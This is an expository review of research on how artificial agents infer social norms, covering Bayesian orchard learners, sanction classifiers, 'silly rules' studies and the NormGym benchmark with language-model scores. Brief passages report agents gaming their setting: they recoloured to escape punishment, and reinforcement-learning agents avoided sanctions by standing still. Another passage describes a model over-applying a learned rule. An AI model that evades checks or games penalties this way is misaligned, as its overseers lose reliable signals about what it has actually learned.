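The learner in the experiments gives every candidate norm a prior of 0.05. If agents passed up four such apples in a row, its belief would rise to 0.24 after the first, then to 0.66, 0.92 and 0.99.

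In this model compliance depends on temptation, whereas Cranefield and colleagues give their travellers a fixed compliance rate. If the apple were worth 5 without the norm and 2 with it, even someone who believed in the norm would usually take it. Seeing someone take it would then lower the observer's odds on the norm by only about a tenth, but seeing someone leave it would multiply them by 18.

These calculations require the learner to know what other agents want, which is easy in the experiments because every agent values an apple at exactly 1 point. The model is meant to separate shared norms from individual desires, but the experiments don't include the differences in taste that make this difficult for a real newcomer.

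### Acting on a half-believed norm

A learner also has to act before it is sure which norms hold. Weighing every possible set of norms would take too long, so Oldenburg and Tan use two shortcuts.

With thresholding, the agent complies with a norm only once its probability reaches 0.95. With sampling, the agent draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follows that set for 10 or 15 steps and then draws again. If the agent gives a norm a probability of 0.6, it will ignore the norm under thresholding but follow it about 60% of the time under sampling.

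Thresholding makes behaviour steady, and sampling makes agents try out rules they are unsure of. With 68 candidate rules at a probability of 0.05 each, an agent that samples before it has learned anything adopts three or four rules per period on average, by chance.

### One newcomer among three experts

In the first experiment, a learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents, one in each role, who were certain of five norms. Two were prohibitions, one on taking apples from other agents' territory and the other on picking apples where few were left. The other three were obligations, including the cleaner's duty and a duty for farmers to pay cleaners in apples. The learner chose from 68 candidate norms and acted by threshold. A program had generated the candidates by combining features of the world with numerical limits, so they included rules such as "if you're looking towards the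 east, don't move". The researchers ran each condition 13 times.

The learner acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that agents need when they learn by trial and error without a model of their world. The Bayesian learner starts with an accurate model of the world, knowledge of everyone's rewards and a short list of possible norms that includes all the correct ones. The comparison therefore favours it, but also shows how much such knowledge speeds up learning.

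The learner failed to acquire the payment duty, ending with an average belief in that norm of only 0.4. To pay, a farmer had to chase a moving cleaner, and it often failed. The learner treated these failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist. People don't usually conclude that a friend who keeps trying to repay a loan has no duty to repay it. A learner that considered what the farmer was trying to do, as well as whether it succeeded, could avoid this mistake.

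The larger problem was that the learner accepted too many norms. Precision here is the share of accepted norms that were real, and recall is the share of real norms that the learner accepted. Both measures concern the norms themselves, whereas Cranefield and colleagues scored behaviour.

| Steps watched | Five real norms: precision / recall | One real norm: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 0.09 |
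| 150 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.40 |
| 225 | 0.34 / 0.79 | 0.06 / 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.32 / 0.83 | 0.06 / 0.57 |

With five real norms, the learner ended up accepting about four of them and about nine false ones, judging by the final averages. After 75 steps it had accepted only one or two false ones. With one real norm, it also ended up with about nine false ones. The learner still did much better than chance, since accepting all 68 candidates would have given a precision of 0.07 with five real norms and 0.015 with one.

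False beliefs caused by too little data should fade as the learner sees more. Here they multiplied, so at least one of the learner's assumptions must be wrong.

The researchers also tried a community with no norms. They report a precision and recall of zero, which doesn't show how many false norms the learner inferred, since precision would be zero whether it inferred one or thirty.

### Why the learner believes in too many rules

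One cause is that the learner mistakes regularities of its environment for norms. For example, it came to believe that agents must not move when more than 55% of the river is dirty. No agent was following such a rule, but none broke it, because regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty. The cleaning may also have been evidence for the rule, because an agent who believed in the rule would have had an extra reason to keep the river clean.

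The paper calls these cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Its definition of a norm includes them, because a norm holds if all agents comply with it nearly all the time, whether by accident or because they feel bound by it. In the terms of Cialdini and colleagues, the agents' beliefs are about a descriptive norm, and only their private penalty for breaking it makes it feel like an injunctive one.

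Language models made a similar mistake in Wynn and colleagues' experiments when they copied meaningless habits. The models that followed the real norm best also copied these habits the most.

The other cause is that the learner updates each norm separately. Many of the 68 candidates overlap, including seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60% dirt. When a cleaner cleans a river that is 65% dirty, all seven become more probable. Updating them jointly would take into account that one rule is enough to explain the cleaning, so evidence for one version would weaken the case for the others, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

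An invented example with two versions shows the difference. Rule A requires cleaning a river when it is above 30% dirt, rule B requires it above 40%, and each rule has a prior of 0.05. The learner sees a cleaner clean the river three times at 45% dirt. Each cleaning has a probability of 0.8 if at least one rule holds and 0.1 if neither does. The learner then sees one cleaning at 35% dirt, where only rule A applies.

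| | Belief in A, updated separately | Belief in B, updated separately | Belief in A, updated jointly | Belief in B, updated jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After three cleanings at 45% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one more at 35% | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.15 |

The separate learner accepts both rules after three cleanings. The joint learner assigns 98% probability to at least one of them holding, but can't yet tell which. When the cleaner acts at 35%, the joint learner attributes all the cleanings to rule A, and its probability for rule B falls sharply. The separate learner's probability for rule B doesn't change, because a cleaning at 35% is equally probable with and without that rule.

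Some of these surplus beliefs are harmless. Anyone who always cleans the river at 30% also satisfies the rule about 40%, so accepting both changes nothing in practice, although it halves the precision. But a learner that accepts the 30% rule when only the 40% rule is real will do unnecessary work. Oldenburg and Tan don't report how many of the false norms were of each kind. They suggest a compromise between the two methods, in which the learner first updates its belief in each norm separately and then combines the results into beliefs about sets of norms.

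### What the norms did for the community

The second experiment compared communities in which the experienced agents followed all five norms with communities in which they followed none. The agents' combined reward kept rising and few fields dried out when the experienced agents followed the norms, whereas in the other communities fields dried out quickly and rewards did not keep rising in the same way. Cleaning the river made a large difference, but the ban on picking in sparse patches had little effect, perhaps because the apples that agents went without offset the apples it saved.

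The result shows that these norms are good for the orchard, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose them. It is weaker evidence about learning, since three of the four agents already knew the norms. To measure what learning contributed, the researchers would have needed a third kind of community, in which the experts followed the norms and the newcomer never learned them. That comparison would also have shown whether the newcomer's false norms left it worse off.

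### Handing norms to the next generation

A community keeps its norms only if newcomers learn them before the members who know them leave. To test this, Oldenburg and Tan simulated six agents, two in each role, with limited lifespans and staggered ages. Three of the original agents were experts. Whenever an agent died, a "child" with the same appearance replaced it, starting with a belief of 0.05 in every candidate norm. Every 10 steps, each agent sampled a new set of norms from its beliefs and acted on them.

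The ban on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. It applied to everyone at all times, so each child had five others to learn from. The community did not reliably pass on the three obligations, even when agents lived for 600 steps, and eventually forgot them all. A single learner among experts, though, had needed only about 300 steps to learn most of them.

Obligations offer fewer chances to learn. A young cleaner can learn the cleaner's duty only from the other cleaner, and only when the river is dirty. The researchers also suspect that the sampling method makes obligations harder to pass on. An agent that drops a duty from its sample halfway through the job goes back to picking apples. If a duty takes three sampling periods and the agent gives it a probability of 0.8, the agent will complete it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A child who watches this will end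 up less convinced than its parent and will complete the duty even less often. If the child gives the duty a probability of 0.5, it will finish one time in eight.

This suggests that the loss has as much to do with how these agents act as with how they learn. The experiment did not include agents that kept to a duty until they had fulfilled it, so it can't separate the two explanations. It does show that a norm can die out while every member still partly believes in it, because partial compliance gives the next generation only weak evidence of it.

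### Learners who copy learners

The last experiment had no experts. Three learners, one in each role, started with a belief of 0.05 in every candidate norm. They acted by sampling, and each treated the others as if they knew the norms. The learners came to agree on several rules that none of them had held at the start.

In the apple example, this can start when one agent happens to draw the rule against taking apples from other territories and passes one up. A second agent assumes that the first knows the rules, so its own belief in the rule rises from 0.05 to 0.24. It now follows the rule in about one period in four instead of one in twenty, and each time it does, the first agent becomes more confident too. After a few rounds both are nearly certain, although their only evidence is each other's guesses.

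If the second agent had known that the first was guessing, it would not have changed its belief on seeing the apple left untouched, because a guesser tries out the rule just as often whether or not the community has it. The false assumption that saves so much computation therefore also allows norms to emerge where there were none.

The agents are not obviously making a mistake. Their belief is false at first, since no such norm exists, and their evidence for it is circular. But by the end all three follow the rule, expect the others to follow it and mind breaking it, so the norm has become real and the prediction they drew from that evidence is correct.

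However, the process doesn't favour useful rules. The most common norms included "don't move when more than 60% of the river is dirty" and a duty for egalitarians to clean the river at 30% dirt, each in 8 of the 13 runs. (The paper prints the frequency as 0.61%, which is impossible with 13 runs, so it must be a fraction.) The cleaning duty is useful, but the ban on moving would keep the cleaner from reaching a dirty river. In 6 runs the agents agreed not to move while facing east. Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the private penalty for violations, which keeps agents following a rule even if it harms them all. They expect better norms from agents that think strategically about which rules to follow. They also cite work suggesting that pointless rules can help stabilise a normative system.

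The published graph shows only the five leading norms among those that ended with a belief of at least 0.95, so the curves had to go up. This makes it hard to judge from the graph how often agreement arises.

Experiments with people show another way a rule can arise from successive learners' assumptions. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, told participants that purple berries were poisonous to Glerks, the invented islanders from the ribbon experiment. The participants imagined being Glerk parents and wrote what they would tell a child. Others read these messages and wrote their own, continuing for four generations. Four other stories involved dangers such as snakes and tigers.

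Over the generations, more and more parents left out the reason and wrote only "Don't eat the purple berries", and readers tended to take a bare instruction as a rule. On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that the action was forbidden rose from 3.5 among people who read the original story to 4.3 in the fourth generation, and agreement that Glerks are punished for it rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The averages are still close to the middle of the scale, so the change was from mild doubt to mild agreement. Nobody in the chain set out to create a norm, and each generation only slightly misread the one before. Unlike the ban on facing east, the rule about berries still protects those who follow it.

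### Later versions of the model

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, applied the same kind of update to simulated doctors in a vertigo clinic. The researchers considered useless norms unacceptable in medicine and suggested that such norms arise by chance or when groups of agents reinforce one another's beliefs, as in an echo chamber. Their remedy is to have agents test their norms every 100 steps and adjust their beliefs according to the results.

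In each run, the agents had to find two real protocols among eight candidates. One required doctors to use the three most common diagnostic tests, and the other required them to attend regular teaching sessions. After 5,000 steps, the agents' average belief was highest for these two protocols, at 0.87 and 0.80. However, the simulation rewarded agents for following these protocols and penalised them for breaking either one. Agents could therefore identify the protocols by trying them out, which might not work for a real community's arbitrary customs. The researchers say that agents should eventually be able to find useful protocols without these outside rewards and penalties. *Modeling Descriptive Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Derevitskii and Kovalchuk, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same team, uses differential equations to model how descriptive norms spread.

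The 2024 orchard model is also limited in practice by its fixed list of candidates and the time it spends on planning. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids both limits when predicting a single agent's next action. A language model writes short computer programs, such as "carry toys to chairs", that could explain the agent's observed behaviour. Bayesian inference then weighs the programs. Each program gives probability 1 − ε to the action it predicts and divides ε, a small allowance for error, among all the other actions. The prior favours short programs. Since each program directly states what to do next, the observer doesn't need to plan for every hypothesis.

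On a simulated building site, this method predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. It could supply a norm learner with candidate norms that no researcher had thought of. But a program describes one agent's routine and doesn't distinguish habits from obligations. To turn the method into a norm learner, researchers would have to add the assumptions that everyone shares some of the rules and minds when they are broken.

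### What sanctions would add

Nobody in the orchard punishes or praises anyone, although the 68 candidate norms include a duty to sanction violators. Oldenburg and Tan wanted to study how agents learn the content of norms, and they note that designers can often build machines that want to comply. They describe three ways to add sanctions for agents that don't want to. A sanction could be a basic action, such as the beam that agents in Melting Pot can fire at one another. It could be a learned strategy, such as taking apples from a thief. Or it could follow from a further norm that obliges members to punish violations. Because the model separates belief in a norm from what an agent loses by breaking it, researchers could then measure how much sanctions serve as evidence of a norm and how much they motivate compliance.

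Sanctions would help correct the errors that these learners made. If other agents scolded a farmer who failed to pay, the learner could tell a duty that is hard to fulfil from no duty at all. If someone moved while the river was filthy and nobody objected, the ban on moving that the learner had inferred by accident would become less probable. Sanctions could also provide evidence that some artificial learners use more easily. In *NormGym*, Li and colleagues found that language-model agents learned from their own violations but hardly at all from watching others, and watching others is the only source of evidence in the orchard.

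## Learning from public sanctions without a list of candidate norms

The learner in the orchard can learn only norms among its 68 candidates. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) use no such list. Each of their agents trains a neural network to predict from a scene whether the group would punish the behaviour in it, without ever considering a rule such as "cleaners must clean the river". The researchers call this design the Classifier Norm Model because the network is a classifier, meaning that it sorts its inputs into categories.

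### Predicting what the group will punish

The agents live in a grid world and can zap anyone within about three squares with a beam. An agent has a sanctioning opportunity whenever it could zap another. Zapping counts as disapproval, and letting the opportunity pass counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these opportunities and their outcomes, including those it did not witness. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a database in which self-driving cars log every honk. They make sanctions public because the owners of competing agents may be unable or unwilling to share the agents' rewards.

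Each agent goes through the following steps many times:

1. It takes from the record the picture that a potential punisher saw just before deciding, an image 88 pixels wide and 88 high.
2. Its classifier turns the picture into a number between 0 and 1, the prediction that a zap will follow.
3. It compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the classifier to reduce the error.
4. If the agent itself zaps somebody, it gains α points when its classifier gave the scene 0.5 or more, and loses β points when the classifier gave it less.
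5. It adjusts its own behaviour to increase the total of its ordinary rewards and these extra ones.

With Ψ for the classifier's output, the error in step 3 is

error = −log Ψ if the punisher zapped, and −log(1 − Ψ) if not

A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if a zap follows and 2.3 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The extra reward applies only to punishing, so agents get no bonus for complying and lose nothing by overlooking an offence. They learn to comply to avoid being zapped. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second within 50 steps takes 10 points from it and removes it from the game for another 25.

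The classifier gets context from the picture. If agents zap idlers near ripe berries and ignore them elsewhere, it can learn the difference without anyone having defined "near ripe berries" as a context. But it cannot learn a norm that depends on something the picture doesn't show, such as what the target did a minute ago. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore made agents change colour according to their latest work. The classifier could not learn the conditional norms of Cranefield and colleagues, such as "after the isolation ward, stay out of the kitchen", unless the ward left a visible mark on people. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on snippets of video could learn more kinds of norm.

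### From stray zaps to a shared norm

The researchers used two games in which agents have to cooperate and also agree on how. In the planting game, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries. Berries regrow faster when there are more of the same colour, so everyone gains if the group plants a single colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. In the cleaning game, apples grow well only if agents concentrate on one of two kinds of pollution. Planting and cleaning earn nothing directly, so each agent would rather leave them to others. Agents take on the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and tend to turn grey when they only eat.

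The comparison agents used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, A3C, without the classifier and its rewards. Over 20 runs of the planting game, groups with classifiers ended up with more than half the berries in one colour on average. They also earned more than the comparison groups, even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. In 10 runs of the cleaning game, they focused more on one kind of pollution and again earned more. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the planting game and rose in the cleaning game, so they did not earn more by punishing less. Agents that stopped working, or worked towards a different colour from the majority, were more likely to be zapped than in the comparison groups.

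Some groups settled on blue berries, even though no agent prefers them. If agents happen to plant blue early on and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn to predict those zaps, the extra reward encourages more of them, and planting blue becomes a norm. The orchard learners who copied each other's guesses arrived at pointless rules in a similar way.

In the cleaning game, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested groups whose agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves. These groups earned more than the comparison groups but less than groups with the full record. The researchers normally stop training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they kept training it in the cleaning game, earnings rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops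 classifying it as something the group disapproves of.

Such a classifier learns to recognise offenders by their appearance, so agents can escape punishment by changing how they look. In an early version of the planting game, agents rapidly recoloured berries just to avoid looking like idlers, and the researchers had to change the rule for turning grey.

These experiments are good evidence that a group can develop norms without anyone representing a rule. They are weaker evidence about how newcomers learn a community's existing norms, because all the agents start learning together.

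### What the classifier's number means

A Bayesian learner can also predict sanctions. If its candidate norms are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, it averages over them:

P(sanction | scene) = Σ P(norm) × P(sanction | scene, norm)

P(norm) is the posterior probability of each candidate norm. The classifier estimates the left side of this equation directly and has nothing that corresponds to the right side. It may correctly predict that the group will zap a grey agent without estimating the probability that "everyone must plant" is a norm.

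The classifier also doesn't measure how much evidence each output is based on. An output of 0.5 can mean that the group is divided over a behaviour or that the training data included nothing like it. A Bayesian learner that keeps a distribution over approval rates can distinguish these cases.

Because zaps are rare, the researchers train the classifier on 32 zaps and 1,024 missed opportunities at a time and give the two groups equal total weight. A perfectly trained classifier would therefore overstate the probability of a zap, giving it as if zaps and missed opportunities were equally common. Suppose agents zap 2% of those within range, but 6% of grey ones. The output would be 0.76 for a grey agent and 0.33 for an agent of a colour that agents zap only 1% of the time.

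An output above 0.5 therefore means that agents punish this kind of scene more often than average. Some scenes will score above 0.5 in almost any group, even one where agents zap each other only to get at the berries. The classifier has no equivalent of the "no norm" hypothesis that Cranefield and colleagues use as a baseline, which helps explain how stray zaps can become norms.

### Pointless rules as evidence of enforcement

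A newcomer may know all the rules without knowing whether anyone enforces them. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that apparently pointless rules help people find this out. They call a rule "silly" if breaking it has no direct material effect on anyone else, even if the rule means a lot to the community.

Their example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. A learner that tried to infer the purpose of each step would probably drop the smoking. But the Awá mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

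In the model, agents know the rules but not what share of the group punishes violations. Each interaction involves a possible victim, a bystander and an outsider who obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. When an important rule is at stake, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. When a silly rule is at stake, the victim's payoff is zero. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction to signal that they are punishers. Agents can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero, so without this loss, membership is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. The loss raises that threshold somewhat.

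An agent starts with two numbers, a and b, which act like earlier sightings of punishers and non-punishers. It adds 1 to a for each punisher it meets and 1 to b for each non-punisher, and estimates

P(the next bystander is a punisher) = a / (a + b)

This is the same kind of counting that gave the approval rates for the library and the boardroom. An agent with a = 30 and b = 20 starts with an estimate of 0.60, and one non-punisher lowers it only to 0.59. An agent with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8 also starts at 0.60 but drops to 0.40 after one non-punisher, so it could leave a good group because of bad luck.

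Silly rules let an agent gather more evidence before it risks much. Interactions about silly rules are added to the important ones, so if they make up nine in ten interactions, an agent sees about nine low-stakes tests of enforcement for each one that could hurt it. The researchers prove that if signalling doesn't reduce an agent's reward, the agent loses almost nothing through its ignorance when the share of silly interactions is close to 100%.

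They then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each setting.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Starting counts | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group, confident members | 60% | 30 and 20 | Only a cost, and groups shrink or collapse more often |
| Members lose confidence without good reason | 60% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups keep more members if signalling is cheap |
| Enforcement really has declined | 40% | 1.2 and 0.8 | Groups break up sooner, which is better for members |

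In the second situation, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly interactions still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

The argument holds only if the same people enforce both kinds of rule. In a community that is strict about dress but lax about theft, someone who judged its attitude to theft by its attitude to dress would be badly wrong. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules about enforcement vary substantially between societies, so a newcomer would have to learn whether the assumption holds.

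Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to differ between places only for a reason, while silly rules can differ for any reason or none. A learner with a hierarchical prior should therefore rely heavily on its experience of other towns when estimating rules about speeding, and much less when estimating rules about dress.

### A second taboo in the berry world

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found a different benefit of pointless rules in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents gather berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison acts only after 100 steps, when it cuts the value of every later berry to 1 point. By then an agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one was poisonous.

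The researchers compared three conditions. In the first there were no rules. In the second, pink berries were taboo, meaning that eating one marked the eater with a colour that only other agents could see. In the third, pink berries and one harmless kind were both taboo. Agents could zap each other, with these effects:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
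| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of taboos, because punishment came much sooner than the poison took effect, but never learned to without rules. They avoided it better with the additional pointless taboo. In the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods, groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one, although the difference in the sixth did not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Later in training, agents with two taboos even ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one.

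Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing and complying. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more practice. Once enforcement is quick and reliable, agents can more easily learn which berries to avoid. Groups that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth. The correlation was −0.79 across the 15 groups with one taboo, but −0.39 and not statistically significant across the 15 groups with two.

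To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers placed copies of them in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents from groups with two taboos were quicker to punish the marked agent and more likely to avoid the poisonous berry. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, also varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison worked. The benefit of the pointless taboo tended to be larger in more crowded and more difficult settings, though it did not rise steadily.

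The experiment does not show that a rule has to be pointless to help. The second taboo doubled the number of punishable berries, and a second useful taboo might have given agents just as much practice. The agents also never had to discover the norms from others' behaviour, because the program marked offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The pointless rule mainly gave agents practice, rather than information about the community as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model.

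### Later work with language-model agents

All three studies used simple simulated agents. More recent work uses agents built on language models, which already contain much information about human customs and let the agents criticise each other in words. In *Normative Modules* (2024), such agents live in a village where chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. When there are several chieftains, the other villagers follow only one and criticise people according to that chieftain's announcements. An agent with a module for tracking norms generally learned to follow the instructions of the chieftain the group followed more often than an agent without one. This agent has to find out whose classification the group enforces, which Köster and colleagues' agents never had to do.

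*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) states the norms in each agent's instructions, so the agents don't have to learn what they are, and studies how to enforce them when agents can report one another. In the simplest version, any agent that is reported is removed and earns nothing more. Because the agents compete for a limited total reward, they have a motive to make false reports, and a newcomer who treated every removal as evidence of an offence could easily be misled.

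Li and colleagues return to hidden norms in *NormGym*. As in Vinitsky and colleagues' games, the newcomer sees what everyone does and who is sanctioned. Here the sanctions are much more reliable evidence, because they follow every breach of the hidden norm and nothing else. Arbitrary norms are useful in such tests because a language model can't predict them from its training data.

### Completing a pattern or inferring a rule

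Researchers disagree about whether people who follow norms represent them as rules at all. Leibo and colleagues argue that most of the time they don't. In their theory, a person is like an actor with a language model for a brain, who decides what to do in four steps:

1. The current situation enters a working memory.
2. The actor retrieves similar episodes and any relevant instructions.
3. The network fills in answers to the questions "What kind of situation is this?", "What kind of person am I?" and "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"
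4. The last answer becomes the action, and the actor stores the whole episode in memory.

Precedents function like evidence in a Bayesian model. An action becomes more probable as more of the actor's relevant memories show people doing it rather than something else. A sanction is also a piece of context. For example, hearing a friend call the prime minister's conduct inappropriate changes what a listener expects of prime ministers, even though the remark punishes nobody.

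This sets the theory apart from the Classifier Norm Model, even though four of its authors, including Leibo, also worked on that model. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents maximise a numerical reward, and the designers had to choose the values of α, β and every berry. Leibo and colleagues consider this a weakness of all such models, because small changes in these numbers can change the results greatly. They make a similar objection to methods that infer people's desires from their behaviour, which usually assume that tastes stay the same.

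Their theory does include explicit norms, such as laws, which are sentences that people recall and reason with. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, are part of the network, and people struggle to put them into words. With enough repetition, an explicit norm becomes implicit. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether learning implicit norms involves anything like weighing candidate rules.

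As evidence for their view, Leibo and colleagues note that people confidently enforce norms they cannot justify. They also cite two studies. In one, by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, participants who had to do a second mental task stopped producing rationalisations for their moral judgements but made the same judgements. In the other, expert Hadza bow makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that most norms cannot be reduced to formal rules. Even deciding whether a driver broke a speed limit can depend on visibility and on whether children were nearby.

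*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler account of early enforcement. People and other animals like what is familiar, and unexpected events tend to unsettle them. Approved behaviour is usually common, so a child with no idea of a rule may still be friendly to those who conform and unfriendly to those who don't.

Most of this evidence concerns norms that people already know well. People can also use a rule without being able to state it, as they do with the grammar of their own language. The theory covers newcomers in less detail, and its account of how they adopt existing norms is offered as a conjecture. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a longer account of the theory, borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Railton that suggests newcomers do reason. A traveller stranded in Dallas phones an old friend there without hesitating.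 In Tokyo she would hesitate to call another friend, because she doesn't know whether an unexpected call would be welcome or even polite.

The case for rule induction is partly that it is fast. The orchard learner needed about 300 steps to learn most of its norms, whereas the classifiers trained for at least 50 million steps. But the classifiers also had to learn to interpret pixels from scratch. Leibo and colleagues note that a trained language model can pick up a pattern from fewer than five examples in its prompt. The classifiers' slowness seems to come from starting with an untrained network, and a learner without a list of candidate norms need not be slow.

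Generalisation provides a stronger argument. Resemblance to known offenders cannot explain why group size affected the rules that people inferred in the ribbon experiment, whereas a comparison of rules predicts this effect. A pattern-completing network might have learned the same sensitivity from human writing, but the theory does not predict that it will. A network that has learned much of a culture can fit almost any result and therefore predicts less, although Leibo and colleagues claim that relying on this single mechanism makes their account more economical.

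Rules also allow people to justify themselves in public. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared what the law was, and ordinary people enforced it. They could punish the same acts because they could all refer to the same statement. People also pass some norms to one another as sentences, such as the instruction about purple berries in the experiment by Partington and colleagues.

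For designers of norm learners, the two kinds of representation differ most in how mistakes are corrected. If an orchard agent with an explicit list of norms wrongly learns that nobody may move while facing east, its designer can find that norm in the list and delete it. If a classifier makes the same mistake, there is no entry to delete, so the designer has to notice the odd behaviour and retrain the network with better examples. Leibo and colleagues think that people's unspoken norms are equally hard to correct, because they change through repetition, not argument.

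## Testing whether language models can discover a hidden norm

A language model that keeps quiet in a simulated library may only be reproducing a norm from its training text. To test whether models can learn a community's norms, researchers therefore use arbitrary norms, as in *NormGym*.

Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, defines normative competence as a general ability to perceive and predict what a group treats as acceptable. Hadfield claims that anyone dropped into any human community, at any point in history, could work out its norms by watching. A list of norms can't replace this ability, because norms differ between groups, leave gaps and change. In one of Hadfield's examples, a model has learned that drawing only white men is bad, and applies this rule to a picture of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would know that the rule doesn't apply to this picture, or would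 ask what the picture was for.

In *NormGym*, which Hadfield also worked on, Li and colleagues describe normative competence as noticing sanctions, linking them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjusting one's own conduct and how one sanctions others. Their benchmark tests only the newcomer's own conduct, because the newcomer can move or wait but cannot sanction anyone.

### Two hundred steps in a café

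NormGym is a grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a hospital. Six to ten agents, one of them the newcomer, run errands. Each agent wears orange, green or blue to show its social group. A single hidden norm, drawn from a library of 50, applies to all of them.

| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row |
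| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step to the right, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange agents leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right |

The norms are arbitrary, like the "silly rules" of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A model may already know that people queue at counters, but not that the queue in this café bends.

The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 for every step, 5 for a collision and 20 for breaking the norm. Agents are physically able to break the norm, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks the offender for one step.

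The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. At every step the model receives an image and a text description, chooses an action, and writes down its current belief about the norm and how confident it is. The researchers then freeze the last belief and test the model in six new episodes, three in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen. In each test the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm, so a model that takes it can't comply by luck. Joint success means reaching both goals without violating the norm.

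### How the models scored

The table gives joint success as a percentage. All columns except the last refer to the café.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
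| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human for each norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. The errands were not the main obstacle for the strong models, since Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its joint success when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not having learned the norm. The gain was largest for queues, where its score rose from 20.8% to 91.7%.

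Li and colleagues report only the best human result for each norm, because they wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people each played two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If every player had an independent 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The human figure therefore doesn't show that people do better than Claude Opus 5 on average.

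The model scores are also somewhat uncertain because each model learned each norm only once. All three companies have since released newer models, so these results probably understate what language models can do today.

Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler of two designs reached all its goals in the café, but its joint success was 6.7%. With the penalties, it reached only 10.7% of its goals, and its joint success rose only to 8.0%. It spent more than half its time waiting, and in about a fifth of the test episodes it did nothing else. An agent that treats a sanction only as something to avoid can avoid it by standing still, without learning which moves the community allows.

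### Which evidence changed the models' beliefs

To see how the models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare every written belief with the true norm and grade it from 1 to 7. Thirty people checked 300 of these grades and agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it.

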